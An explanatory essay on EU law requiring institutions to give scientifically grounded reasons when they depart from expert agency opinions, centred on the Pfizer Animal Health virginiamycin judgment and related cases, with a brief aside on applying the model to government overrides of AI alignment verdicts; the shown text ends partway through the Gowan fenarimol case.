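# The EU duty to give reasons when overriding scientific agency opinions

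## How EU law separates scientific advice from political decision

In the European Union, scientists assess whether products such as food additives, pesticides and medicines are safe, and political institutions decide whether to allow them. An expert body gives the deciding institution a formal, published assessment called a scientific opinion. The opinion is favourable if the expert body finds the product acceptably safe, and unfavourable if it finds an unacceptable risk or finds that the evidence does not show the product to be safe.

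Under EU law, an institution may override a scientific opinion, which means reaching a result that differs from the conclusion of the competent scientific body. If it could not, unelected experts would decide how much risk the public has to accept. But the institution must give its reasons, because there would be little point in asking for advice that politicians could ignore without explanation. A court can annul the decision if the reasons are inadequate.

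### The institutions, the courts and the expert bodies

Three institutions make the political decisions: the European Commission, which is the EU's executive; the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments; and the directly elected European Parliament. Under Article 289 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament and Council normally adopt laws jointly, on a proposal from the Commission. Those laws set general rules, such as requiring authorisation before anyone may sell a certain kind of additive. The Commission then makes most decisions on single products, usually after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on its draft. Occasionally the Council decides instead.

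Two courts review what the institutions do. Companies and individuals start in the General Court, where they can challenge EU acts that are addressed to them or that affect them directly and individually, a condition that excludes many people. Member states can also sue the Commission there. According to *General Court*, a page on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice only on a point of law, so the higher court does not re-examine the facts. The General Court was called the Court of First Instance until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, which is the name in older judgments.

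The main expert agencies are the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for food and animal feed, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for medicines and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) for chemicals. EFSA gives advice but cannot authorise or ban anything. It does most of its work at the request of the Commission, the Parliament or member states, according to its *About us* page, but can also take up a question on its own initiative. Panels of outside scientists, whom EFSA picks through an open selection, write most of the advice.

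Before EFSA existed, the Commission got scientific advice on food and feed from its own committees. One of them, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), advised it on additives in animal feed. SCAN's opinion on an antibiotic was at issue in *Pfizer Animal Health*, the 2002 judgment from which most of the later law derives.

### Why the EU created EFSA

The older committees lost their credibility over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Legal researcher Karolina Szawlowska writes in *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* (2004) that independent scientists on one committee were supposed to advise the Commission, which would then decide with help from a committee of national representatives and another of interest groups. In practice, she writes, the committees ran both the scientific assessment and the regulation.

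Britain detected BSE in cattle in 1986. In 1996, after scientists had found a possible link to a fatal human brain disease, the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. According to Szawlowska, a European Parliament report of January 1997 accused the Commission of a policy of disinformation towards the public, national authorities and the other EU institutions. The report also found that British officials sat on both the veterinary committee of scientists and the veterinary committee of national representatives, and that both committees worked under intense political pressure. Because of this overlap, an outsider could hardly tell scientific advice from the defence of a national beef industry.

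The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed moving scientific advice out of the Commission and into a new European Food Authority. According to a UK minister's summary from the same month, recorded in Hansard (2000), the Commission wanted to restrict the new body to tasks such as gathering information, assessing risk and giving scientific advice, leaving the power to decide where it was. Two years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), often called the General Food Law, established EFSA and gave it the work of the Commission's scientific committees in its field. The preamble describes EFSA as an independent scientific point of reference, but also calls for a stronger link between those who assess risks and those who manage them.

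Making scientific bodies independent did not settle whose advice counts when they disagree. In September 1999 the French food safety agency advised against lifting France's ban on British beef, because its experts could not rule out that Britain would export infected meat. The EU's own Scientific Steering Committee reviewed the French objections and maintained that the beef was at least as safe as beef from elsewhere in the EU. France kept its ban, the Commission sued, and in December 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against France. The Court did not say which body's opinion should prevail, but Advocate General Mischo, who advised it on the case, had argued that a member state could not rely on its national agency's opinion once the EU committee had considered that agency's objections and found them baseless.

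The 2002 regulation only partly fills the gap. When EFSA and a national agency differ on a substantive scientific point, they must either resolve the difference or publish a joint document that sets out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. Szawlowska notes that EFSA does not have the final word. This helps a politician who wants to override EFSA, since a dissenting national agency can supply the scientific argument.

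### Risk assessment and risk management

The European Parliament and Council wrote the division of labour into the definitions in Article 3 of the regulation. They divided risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger, into four steps. For a pesticide residue on apples, assessors first identify what harm the substance can do, such as liver damage (hazard identification). They then work out how the harm depends on the dose (hazard characterisation) and estimate how much of the residue people eat, including small children who eat a lot of apples (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine these findings to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is (risk characterisation).

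Risk management is the political choice of what to do about the danger. Risk managers weigh the possible policies, consult interested parties and select any necessary controls. Under Article 6 they must "take into account" EFSA's opinions, along with other legitimate factors and, where its conditions apply, the precautionary principle. They must therefore consider an opinion but need not follow it. The preamble's examples of other factors include societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental ones, and whether the controls are enforceable in practice.

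Critics usually object that scientific advice cannot be cleanly separated from political decision. Assessors have to choose which harms to look for and how much evidence is enough, and these choices depend partly on their values. The legal scholar Vesco Paskalev agrees, and in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (2012) he treats science-based regulation as inevitably value-laden. His example is a genetically modified potato that carried a gene for resistance to certain antibiotics. EFSA had given it a favourable opinion for two reasons: the potato was very unlikely to pass the resistance on to people, and the antibiotics were not important in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed those antibiotics as very important, but EFSA kept its conclusion. According to Paskalev, it now treated either reason as sufficient by itself.

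That last step is hard to call purely scientific. Whether a very small chance of losing an important antibiotic is tolerable is a question about acceptable risk, which risk managers are supposed to decide. This weakens the claim that politicians should obey the experts, because the experts' conclusion may contain a value judgment that they had no mandate to make. It also gives politicians an excuse to reject almost any unwelcome finding, since almost any finding contains some such judgment if one looks for it. The law still uses the distinction between scientific advice and political decision as a rough allocation of responsibility, and much then depends on whether each side has to show its reasoning.

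### The duty to state reasons

The obligation to give reasons is much older than EFSA and covers far more than science. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". These reasons normally appear in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU act. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" part of a right to good administration (European Union, 2016). Paul Craig, an Oxford law professor, compares the two duties in *The Right to Good Administration*. The Treaty duty is broader on its face because it applies to legislation as well as administrative decisions, and it has been in the treaties in some form since the Treaty of Rome.

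According to the courts, the duty to give reasons has two purposes. It lets people affected by a decision learn its factual and legal grounds, so that they can judge whether to challenge it. It also lets a court review the decision, which the court could not do without knowing the institution's reasoning. Craig adds that decision-makers are more likely to think a measure through if they have to defend it afterwards.

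An early case about cheap wine illustrates both purposes. Germany asked the Commission for permission to import 450,000 hectolitres of wine, as raw material for a spirit, at an old and lower rate of duty. The Commission allowed 100,000, explaining that Europe produced plenty of wine and that a larger quota would seriously disturb the market. In 1963 the Court of Justice found this too vague because the Commission had not specified the size of the surplus or made clear why the disturbance would follow. The judges could see these gaps without knowing anything about the wine trade. The gaps meant that Germany could not tell what it would have to disprove and the judges had no figures to check.

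Neither the Treaty article nor the Charter article mentions scientific agencies. Article 296 requires acts to refer only to opinions that the Treaties require, whereas ordinary legislation provides for EFSA's opinions. The duty to explain a departure from expert advice with reasons of comparable scientific weight comes from the *Pfizer* judgment. Some laws on particular products also require the Commission to explain a difference from an agency's opinion. Since a 2019 reform, the General Food Law has also included a general principle that the public should receive information on how risk managers reached their decisions and which factors they considered. This principle concerns public communication and is separate from the statement of reasons in the act.

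Published reasons can also constrain an authority later. Paskalev imagines a regulator that subsidises strawberry farmers to improve public health. If strawberries turn out to be unhealthy, the regulator comes under pressure to end the subsidy. If it had said the aim was rural development, the same discovery would change nothing. Likewise, when an institution overrides its experts on one stated ground, its opponents know what new evidence would weaken its position.

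### What counts as an override, and in which direction

The duty to give reasons works differently depending on whether an EU institution ignores a scientific opinion, departs from it, follows it in part or makes no decision. These cases are easy to confuse. Suppose EFSA issues a favourable opinion on a new sweetener for use in soft drinks and baby food.

The Commission ignores EFSA's opinion if it refuses to authorise the sweetener without addressing EFSA's findings in the decision's recitals. This is the clearest breach, because the law requires the Commission to take those findings into account. The Commission departs from the opinion if it refuses authorisation but sets out EFSA's conclusion and explains why it reached a different result. This is lawful in principle, and any court case will depend on how good the explanation is.

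The Commission follows EFSA's opinion in part if it allows the sweetener in soft drinks but refuses it in baby food. Only the refusal overrides the opinion, so only the refusal needs an explanation for departing from the experts' conclusion. Partial agreement can also be less visible. The Commission might accept all of EFSA's findings about toxicity but still refuse the sweetener because it wants a wider margin of safety for infants than EFSA assumed. It would then accept the science and disagree only with the level of risk that EFSA treated as acceptable.

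The Commission may also fail to reach a decision, either because its draft does not win a majority among the national representatives or because it never sends them one. The manufacturer still cannot sell the sweetener, so for the time being the effect is the same as a refusal. But the duty to give reasons under Article 296 applies to legal acts, and without an act there are no recitals for anyone to read or a court to examine. National governments' repeated deadlocks over genetically modified crops raise this problem.

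Overrides can also be towards caution or towards permission. An override towards caution restricts something the experts found acceptable. For example, the Commission might ban a food colouring that EFSA considers safe, on the grounds that long-term data on children are limited. An override towards permission allows something the experts did not find acceptable. For example, EFSA might conclude that the evidence does not show a cheese preservative to be safe, and the Commission might keep it on the market because producers have no substitute.

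Article 7 of the General Food Law expressly allows provisional protective measures when an assessment has identified a possible harm but scientific uncertainty persists, provided that the measures are proportionate and the institution reviews them within a reasonable time. The law has no equivalent article allowing a product onto the market because the experts may have been too cautious. An institution that permits a product against scientific advice must therefore rely on the other legitimate factors or on a scientific argument of its own.

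The European record may help answer whether a similar duty, backed by judicial review, could make it politically damaging for a government to override a negative alignment verdict on an AI system. Such a verdict would be a technical body's formal finding on whether the system is safely aligned enough to scale up or release. Releasing the system despite a negative verdict would be an override towards permission, meaning that the government allows something the technical body advised against.

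## What the Pfizer Animal Health judgment decided

On 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The EU's scientific committee for animal nutrition, SCAN, had seen no immediate danger in it and had not advised a ban. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, had sued the Council. Although Pfizer lost, the judges set out what an institution must do to override its scientific advisers.

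### From a Danish ban to an EU ban

The Court of First Instance first described the science as it stood in 1998 (Tribunal de Primera Instancia, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo*, 2002, official Spanish text). Farmers gave poultry, pigs and calves small doses of antibiotics so that the animals would reach slaughter weight sooner and on less feed. Scientists broadly agreed that this practice increased resistant bacteria in livestock, but disagreed about how likely the resistance was to pass to people and how much harm that would do.

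Virginiamycin had been used only as a growth promoter for more than thirty years. But it belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that includes two human medicines: pristinamycin, which French doctors had long used, and Synercid, which the United States had authorised and Europe had not. Bacteria that become resistant to one streptogramin can also resist the others (cross-resistance). Doctors saw the family as a possible last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment at the time. The fear was that resistant bacteria would spread from farms to people, through meat or direct contact, and make streptogramins useless against these infections. Everyone in the case accepted that nobody had yet proved such a transfer for streptogramins.

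Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998 under a safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives, which let a member state suspend an authorised additive based on new data or a new assessment of old data. The Danish State Veterinary Laboratory had reported that bacteria from animals and bacteria from infected hospital patients in France carried the same resistance gene, satA. It thought resistant bacteria could very probably pass from animals to people. It conceded that there was no serious risk to public health for the time being, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but it worried that they would need them in the future.

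Sweden was also pressing for a ban. When it joined the EU, it won permission to keep its own ban on antibiotics in feed until the end of 1998. The EU institutions had to decide by then whether to change the EU rules as Sweden wanted.

At the Commission's request, SCAN gave an opinion on 10 July 1998. It found that Denmark had produced no new evidence of streptogramin resistance passing from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. It concluded that the Danish data did not justify the emergency ban and that virginiamycin posed no imminent risk to public health in Denmark. SCAN shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in livestock, but considered a full assessment of that risk impossible without measurements of how much resistance actually transferred. It was confident that no harm would occur while scientists collected those measurements, and very probably not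 for some years afterwards.

A week later, Danish officials reported a new experiment to the standing committee, in which national representatives vote on the Commission's drafts. Researchers at the Danish laboratory had found that satA could move between two nearly identical strains of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* inside living rats. Until then they had shown this only outside a living animal. Denmark asked the Commission and SCAN to reconsider. At its meeting on 5 November, SCAN recorded, without explanation, that the study contained no new information on the subject.

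The standing committee gave no opinion in the procedural sense, meaning that it reached no qualified majority for or against the Commission's draft. Under the directive's default rule, the Commission then had to send its proposal to the Council. If the Council had not acted within fifteen days, the Commission would have adopted the proposal itself, unless a simple majority in the Council had voted against it. The deadlock therefore still led to a legal act with recitals that a court could examine.

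On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics and required the Commission to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000 in light of new research. Pfizer sued in January 1999 but failed to get the ban suspended while the case was pending. The judgment came more than three and a half years after Pfizer sued.

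### The precautionary principle as the Court applied it

Pfizer mainly complained that the institutions had acted out of political expediency and without enough scientific evidence. It said they had in effect asked for proof of zero risk, which no manufacturer can supply. The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which the Treaty mentioned but did not define, so the judges had to decide what it allowed.

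The Court of First Instance held that an institution may act to protect public health while scientists are still unsure whether a risk exists or how large it is. It need not wait for proof or for people to fall ill. But it may not act on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically, and the available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it. Nor may the institution aim for zero risk, because nobody can show that an antibiotic in feed will never do any harm.

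The judges also distinguished a hazard, which is anything that could harm health, from a risk, which depends on how probable the harm is. Pfizer admitted that virginiamycin was a hazard. The Council admitted at the hearing that a hazard alone would not have justified the ban, since every modern medicine is hazardous in that sense. That left the two sides arguing about whether the evidence showed that harm was probable enough to count as a risk.

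Scientists estimate that probability, but the Court left it to the political institutions to decide how much risk society should accept. In doing so, the institutions may consider how severe the harm would be, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. The Court placed this decision under "risk assessment", a term that the General Food Law reserves for the scientists' work. The institutions must still obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency.

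If missing data make a full assessment impossible, the institution may either wait for more research or act on what it has. SCAN thought there was time to collect the missing data, but the Council did not want to take the chance of waiting. Their disagreement was therefore partly about how long to tolerate an uncertain risk, which the Court treated as a political question.

The institutions had to show that they had obtained a thorough assessment, and that it gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that a risk existed. They did not have to prove that virginiamycin endangered people. On the substance, the judges would intervene only for a manifest error of assessment, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. Because they left the institutions so much discretion, the judges attached more weight to procedure, above all to the duty to examine all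 the relevant facts carefully and impartially. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* (2023) describes a "long-running debate" about how strict such review is and should be.

### What an institution must do to depart from an opinion

Paragraphs 193 to 210 of the judgment set out the test for overriding an opinion. Pfizer accepted that SCAN's opinion did not legally bind the institutions. Two trade associations supporting Pfizer, Fedesa for animal-health companies and Fefana for feed-additive makers, argued that it did, relying on the 1998 judgment in *Lilly Industries*.

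*Lilly Industries* concerned limits on the residues that veterinary medicines may leave in food. According to the summary of the judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, the Commission could not refuse to set such a limit for a substance merely because a Council moratorium kept the substance off the market. The judges in *Pfizer* distinguished this precedent in one paragraph, because the rules in *Lilly Industries* required the Commission to consult the scientific committee within a fixed period before making a proposal, whereas the directive on feed additives did not. The reasoning is thin, since a duty to consult experts does not obviously imply a duty to follow their advice. Still, it meant that manufacturers of feed additives could not use *Lilly Industries* to argue that SCAN's advice was binding.

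The Council took the opposite position, arguing that SCAN advised the Commission, so nothing SCAN wrote could influence the Council. The judges rejected this as well. They held the Council answerable for the Commission's risk assessment because it had not obtained its own and had endorsed a Commission proposal that relied mainly on SCAN's analysis. If the Council's argument had succeeded, an institution could have avoided the duty to give reasons by letting another institution commission the advice.

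After rejecting both positions, the judges described how the institution should consult the experts. The institution puts factual questions to the committee, and the committee replies with a reasoned analysis of the facts in the light of current knowledge. The institution must then judge how much weight the reply deserves. Under paragraph 198, it must check whether the committee's reasoning is full, consistent and relevant.

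Under paragraph 199, an institution that decides not to follow the opinion must give specific reasons, compare them with the opinion's findings and explain why it is not following those findings. Its reasons must be at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. A recital that merely noted public concern about antibiotics would fail because it would not address SCAN's findings.

Politicians are not expected to do the science themselves. They can ask the same committee for a further opinion or rely on other evidence of at least equal weight. If they accept only part of the opinion, they can also use any of its reasoning they do not dispute. The Council mostly did this in *Pfizer*, citing SCAN's concern about the reservoir of resistance genes, its confirmation of cross-resistance and its worry about the spread of resistant hospital infections. Unlike SCAN, the Council concluded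 from these points that the EU should act at once.

Two Spanish livestock associations objected that the Council could not contradict SCAN without a rival risk assessment. The judges agreed that a new opinion might be useful, but found no rule that required one. They pointed out that SCAN's own rules of procedure obliged it to publish a scientific explanation and any minority views along with its answer. The political authority needs that material to decide whether to act and how.

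SCAN openly acknowledged gaps in the data, and those admissions gave the Council much of what it needed to override the opinion. If SCAN had admitted none, the Council would have had to find scientific support elsewhere. The judgment therefore gives an expert committee that cares about the outcome some incentive to understate its doubts, although an opinion that hides them would be easier to attack as incomplete.

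In paragraph 201, the Court explains why the experts do not make the final decision. The Commission is politically accountable to the European Parliament. The members of SCAN have scientific legitimacy, but they are unelected and bear no political responsibility. In the Court's view, scientific legitimacy is not enough to justify exercising public authority.

That argument concerns who may decide. It does not give politicians scientific expertise, so the requirement in paragraph 199 for reasons of equal scientific quality still applies to them. The judges later added that a political authority can do its job only if its own departments understand the science well enough to grasp the full implications of the experts' analysis. An authority without officials who can read a scientific opinion critically would therefore struggle to write adequate reasons for an override, even if it had good ones.

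### Health as the only ground for departing

Paragraph 203 limits the kind of reason an institution can give. The ban aimed to protect human health, so the institutions' disagreement with SCAN had to be "founded on that objective alone", according to the Court's English press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). They also had to examine all the relevant aspects of the case properly, carefully and impartially, including the reasoning that led SCAN to its findings.

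Pfizer's side alleged that the Swedish deadline and alarm in the media were improper motives for the decision. The judges accepted that the institutions had kept the deadline in mind throughout, and the Council had mentioned it in the first recital. They said it might have been an extra incentive to act but was not the main reason. They found no evidence that media fears had swayed the risk assessment. The word "alone" therefore doesn't rule out other pressures, as long as health is the main reason for the decision, and a company that suspects otherwise has to produce evidence.

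An override for economic reasons would be harder to defend. If the Council had banned virginiamycin because shoppers abroad were avoiding European pork and exporters were losing sales, those losses could not have justified departing from SCAN's opinion under paragraph 203. The ban would have been lawful only if the Council also had a health reason of the required scientific quality.

The judges did not have to consider the opposite and harder case, in which SCAN found virginiamycin dangerous but the Council kept it on the market to protect pig farmers' income. Read literally, paragraph 203 covers measures that aim to protect health, and a permission granted for the sake of farmers is not such a measure. A lawyer for the Council could therefore argue that the paragraph does not apply.

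But on that reading, politicians could rely on economic reasons to be less careful than the experts but not to be more careful. This is hard to reconcile with the Treaty duty to ensure a high level of health protection, on which the judges repeatedly relied. It is also hard to reconcile with the directive, which allowed an additive to be authorised only if there was no serious health reason to reserve it for medical use. A more plausible reading is that economic reasons never count as a disagreement with scientists about how dangerous something is. At most, they are a reason to tolerate a danger that the scientists have described correctly, if the legislation lets the institution weigh them. The Council would then have to state in its recitals that it was accepting a risk to human health to protect farm incomes.

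Economic costs were relevant in *Pfizer* as an argument against the ban. A health measure must not be disproportionate to its aim, so a company can argue that a ban costs too much for what it achieves. Pfizer and its supporters made that argument, but the judges found the ban proportionate despite the uncertainty.

### Whether the Council distorted SCAN's opinion

An institution could more easily satisfy the requirement in paragraph 199 by misreporting the opinion it claims to answer. Pfizer and its supporters accused the Council of misreporting SCAN's opinion in five recitals, and the judges compared each recital with what SCAN had written.

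The judges readily accepted recital 15, in which the Council reported SCAN's finding of no immediate danger in Denmark. Recital 16 was a closer question. There the Council wrote that SCAN had recognised a "potential" risk to people from resistance genes in livestock. Pfizer argued that SCAN had doubted whether the resistance passed to people at all. SCAN had called some of the Danish laboratory's transfer data misleading and its method artificial, because the researchers had used a single strain as both donor and recipient of the gene. The judges took "potential" to mean only that SCAN had not excluded a link. They also noted that the Council had openly recorded the Commission's disagreement with SCAN on whether a full assessment had to come first.

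Pfizer next complained that the Council had stressed the spread of resistant hospital infections without mentioning that they were rare in Denmark. In SCAN's figures, fewer than 1% of Danish strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* resisted the antibiotic methicillin, compared with 3% in the Netherlands, 8% in the United Kingdom and 30% in France. The judges answered that the Council was legislating for the whole Community. SCAN's reassurance about Denmark did not settle whether France, for instance, had a problem. It seems that an institution can depart from an opinion more easily when the experts' conclusion is narrower in scope than the decision.

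The best evidence for Pfizer came from France, where farmers used virginiamycin and doctors used pristinamycin. After more than twenty years of both, only about 5% of staphylococci were resistant to pristinamycin. In a survey of roughly 1,000 methicillin-resistant samples from French hospitals, 98.5% still responded to both pristinamycin and Synercid. Fedesa and Fefana objected that recital 18, on cross-resistance, gave a very different impression. The judges replied that the Council had written only that cross-resistance existed, which SCAN had confirmed, and that whether it had so far made the medicines less effective was a separate matter.

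That is correct, but recital 18 omits how little damage the French had found. On this point the judges checked whether the Council's statement was accurate but did not require the Council to include the contrary evidence.

The last dispute was about resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint that researchers had found in a Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys. SCAN considered it unsound to generalise from one case, and Pfizer's supporters said that the Council had suppressed this criticism. The Council had written that one case did not permit a generalisation, but added that the Commission saw it as an indication, which other cases might confirm. The judges rejected the claim of distortion on all five recitals because they considered that the Council had reported SCAN's findings and drawn different conclusions from them.

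### The rat study and the "exceptional circumstances" rule

The Council had described the experiment on live rats as an important new element. Pfizer asked how the Council could know that without a scientific opinion on the study. The directive did not require the Commission to consult SCAN before withdrawing an authorisation, let alone to consult it twice. But the judges held that, when the science is especially complex, an institution may act without the competent committee's opinion on relevant data only in exceptional circumstances, and only if it can otherwise guarantee scientific objectivity.

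The Council first claimed that SCAN's remark of 5 November was an opinion on the study. The judges disagreed, because the Commission had not made the written request that the procedure required and SCAN had given no explanation. Without one, nobody could tell whether the Commission had understood SCAN's view before rejecting it. If SCAN had been slow or unwilling, the Commission could have set it a deadline.

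The Council also argued that the standing committee had discussed the study and that national scientists had been available to advise its members. The Court rejected this argument because the committee consists of government representatives and does not publish its scientific analysis, which made it a political body regardless of the qualifications of those present. Under the ruling, governments cannot treat a discussion among themselves as a substitute for independent advice. The BSE crisis had recently shown why such a rule was needed.

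The Council succeeded with a narrower argument. In its July opinion, SCAN had already confirmed that satA could transfer between closely related bacteria, but denied that the Danish experiment showed this happening in natural conditions. Pfizer itself had criticised the lack of tests in living animals. The rat study addressed the same question in a living gut, though still under artificial conditions, and the researchers presented their result as an indication rather than proof. The judges concluded that the institutions knew enough about the study's limits to use it to supplement the evidence SCAN had assessed.

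These circumstances were not very exceptional. Follow-up studies on a question that a committee has already examined must be common, and SCAN had told the Commission, briefly, that this one added nothing. The judges took that remark to repeat SCAN's earlier criticism of the method. Pfizer could fairly complain that SCAN's remark was too informal to count as an opinion, and that the Council could still call the study important despite it.

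### Why the evidence was enough

The Court still had to decide whether the Council had made a manifest error in finding a risk. The Council's case was a chain of plausible steps. A Danish survey had found resistant *E. faecium* in 22% of pork products and 54% of poultry products sold in shops. The Dutch case suggested that such bacteria could settle in a person's gut, and the laboratory and rat experiments showed that the resistance gene could move from one bacterium to another. Research on vancomycin similarly found that healthy volunteers who swallowed resistant bacteria from food animals could carry them for a time.

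None of this proved that virginiamycin had ever made a human infection harder to treat. Pfizer said no patient was known to have been infected by streptogramin-resistant *E. faecium* of animal origin. It wanted the EU to start a research programme before deciding, as it said the United States and Australia had done. But Pfizer's own expert, Professor I. Phillips, accepted that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people and called the observation of the Dutch farmer impeccable in itself. Pfizer also agreed that transfer from animals could explain the findings, although it thought other explanations more likely.

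The judges gave weight to how hard the harm would be to undo. Scientists told them at the hearing that resistance is practically irreversible and fades, if at all, only long after farmers stop using the antibiotic. Pfizer argued that new medicines were coming and that *E. faecium* mostly threatened people with weak immune systems. The judges replied that doctors need several antibiotics for the same infection, and that protecting patients with HIV or a transplant is a legitimate aim. They dismissed the action and, as the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) notes in its abstract of the case, rejected Pfizer's claim that the Council had breached its duty to state reasons.

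In *Pfizer*, the institutions overrode expert advice in favour of caution and won, and both facts limit what one can infer from the case. Under the precautionary principle, the Council could rely on the fact that nobody had measured how much resistance transferred. The same lack of data would count against an institution that wanted to permit a product against expert advice, because ignorance of a danger is not evidence of safety. Paragraph 199 demands reasons of equal scientific quality in either direction, but they should be easier to find when the institution only has to show that a worry is well founded. Because the ban survived, the judgment shows only that a court was willing to set a demanding test. Later cases would have to show whether a court would annul an override that failed it.

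### Alpharma and the ban without an opinion

On the same day, the same three judges of the Court of First Instance dismissed a parallel challenge in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). Alpharma was the only European manufacturer of bacitracin zinc, another antibiotic the Council had banned in the same regulation. The judges applied the precautionary principle as they had in *Pfizer*, but in this case nobody had asked SCAN for an opinion on the antibiotic before the ban, so the Council had no expert conclusion to override.

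Alpharma therefore had to argue that the Council should have asked SCAN for an opinion, rather than that it had failed to answer one. The judges repeated that an institution may act without the committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with "adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity". They considered that the Council had met this condition because it had research on other antibiotics of the same class. They accepted that it could apply one rule to the whole class and remove from animal feed any antibiotic that doctors also used. They found no manifest error in the conclusion that bacitracin zinc was a risk to human health.

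The contrast reveals a weakness in the *Pfizer* test. An institution has to rebut an opinion only if one exists, so it has a motive not to request one it expects to be unwelcome. The judges partly addressed this. According to the press release in Times Higher Education, an authority must obtain the competent committee's view even where the legislation does not mention it, unless it can act on an equivalent scientific basis. But in *Alpharma* the judges accepted evidence about a class of antibiotics as that basis, which is easier to assemble than an answer to a specific finding on one product.

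Alpharma also complained that it had not had a proper chance to defend itself. The judges answered that the right to be heard applies to proceedings against a particular person, not to the making of general legislation, even if the legislation affects one company individually. The Council could ban Alpharma's product without first obtaining an expert opinion on it or hearing the company.

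## What counts as adequate reasons and how closely courts check them

Companies that challenge an override often plead several breaches of law at once, and judges sometimes deal with them together. But four of the institution's duties are distinct: it must consult the competent experts, examine all the relevant evidence carefully, state its reasons, and avoid a manifest error of assessment. It can lose its case by breaching any one of them.

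Suppose EFSA finds a preservative for dried fruit safe, but the Commission bans it because kidney disease has risen in a region where people eat a lot of dried fruit. Before the ban, the Commission asked for EFSA's opinion, then collected and considered every study on the preservative and the region. In the recitals, the Commission sets out EFSA's conclusion, explains why it disagrees and gives the regional figures. But those figures show that the disease began to rise seven years before anyone sold the preservative, and that the rise did not speed up after it went on sale. A court could annul the ban for manifest error because the Commission's conclusion does not follow from its evidence, even though it consulted EFSA, investigated fully and explained its decision.

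The Commission could also have breached any of its other duties. If it had never consulted EFSA, the judges could have annulled the ban without looking at the kidney figures. If it had overlooked a large study that found no link, it would have breached the duty to examine the evidence, which EU lawyers call the duty of care. And if it had cited only "concerns about kidney health" in the recitals, its reasons would have been inadequate, however strong the evidence in its files.

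In practice the duties overlap. As Krajewski summarises the case law, the duty of care extends to the quality of the evidence, which must be accurate, reliable, consistent and capable of supporting the conclusion. A conclusion that the evidence cannot support is also a typical manifest error. To prove such an error, a challenger must produce evidence that makes the institution's view of the facts implausible, not merely less convincing than another. Krajewski adds that whether a judge sees an error as "manifest" depends mainly on how clearly and forcefully the lawyers argue the point.

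### The written duties to explain a departure

Judges developed the *Pfizer* test, but legislators had also written a duty to explain into the authorisation procedure for some products. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), a case about appetite suppressants, the Court of First Instance quoted an early version of this duty from a medicines directive. The Commission had to attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" if its draft decision exceptionally departed from the medicines agency's opinion.

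The European Parliament and Council carried this rule over into Article 10 of Regulation 726/2004, which covers medicines that the Commission authorises for the whole EU. They put a similar rule into Article 7 of Regulation 1829/2003 on genetically modified food and feed. That article requires the Commission to explain the differences if its draft decision does not follow EFSA's opinion, but it does not specify that the explanation must be detailed.

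These duties are narrower than the *Pfizer* test in two respects. They apply to the draft decision, so the explanation goes first to the national representatives who will vote on it, whereas the *Pfizer* test applies to the reasons in the final act. They also set no scientific standard. The Commission could comply with the wording of Article 7 by explaining its departure in a few lines of policy argument, but under *Pfizer* it must answer EFSA's findings with reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The written duties are easier to apply, however, because it is clear that the Commission owes an explanation and that national representatives are entitled to see it before voting.

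The reasons the Commission may rely on also differ between the two fields. Under Article 7 of the regulation on genetically modified food, it may consider legitimate factors besides EFSA's opinion. Decisions on authorising medicines depend on a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, and in *Artegodan* the judges held that the only interest to consider in them is public health. The Commission could therefore try to justify refusing a modified maize partly on ethical grounds, but it could not refuse a safe and effective medicine because a rival manufacturer employed more people.

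### Producing reasons and persuading a court

A duty to give reasons can be a duty of production or a duty of persuasion. A duty of production only requires the institution to put forward relevant and intelligible reasons, and the judge checks that they are there. A duty of persuasion also requires the institution to convince the judge that those reasons support its decision. An institution with competent lawyers can almost always meet a duty of production. A duty of persuasion is harder to meet because the judge follows the argument from the evidence to the decision and may find a gap.

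The Court of Justice's *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010) shows why the difference matters. The case concerned fenarimol, a fungicide used mainly on vines, apples and other fruit. The United Kingdom, which assessed it on the EU's behalf, favoured approval in 1996, subject to further information. Because fenarimol might disrupt hormones, the Commission later asked for a study of its effects over the full life cycle of fish. The UK found the risk to fish acceptable, and in January 2004 a working group of the standing committee of national representatives endorsed both the fish study and the UK's wider assessment. However, a separate scientific committee had advised that reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to the risk for humans.

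In October 2004 the Commission informally recommended approving fenarimol for ten years. Several governments raised concerns about hormone disruption, and the Commission's formal draft cut the period to seven years and reduced the number of crops. The standing committee reached no opinion on that draft in March 2006. The Commission then cut the period to eighteen months. The Council neither adopted nor opposed this proposal, so the Commission issued the directive itself. Growers could use fenarimol on tomatoes, aubergines, melons and a few other crops, but no longer on vines, apples or most of its other main crops.

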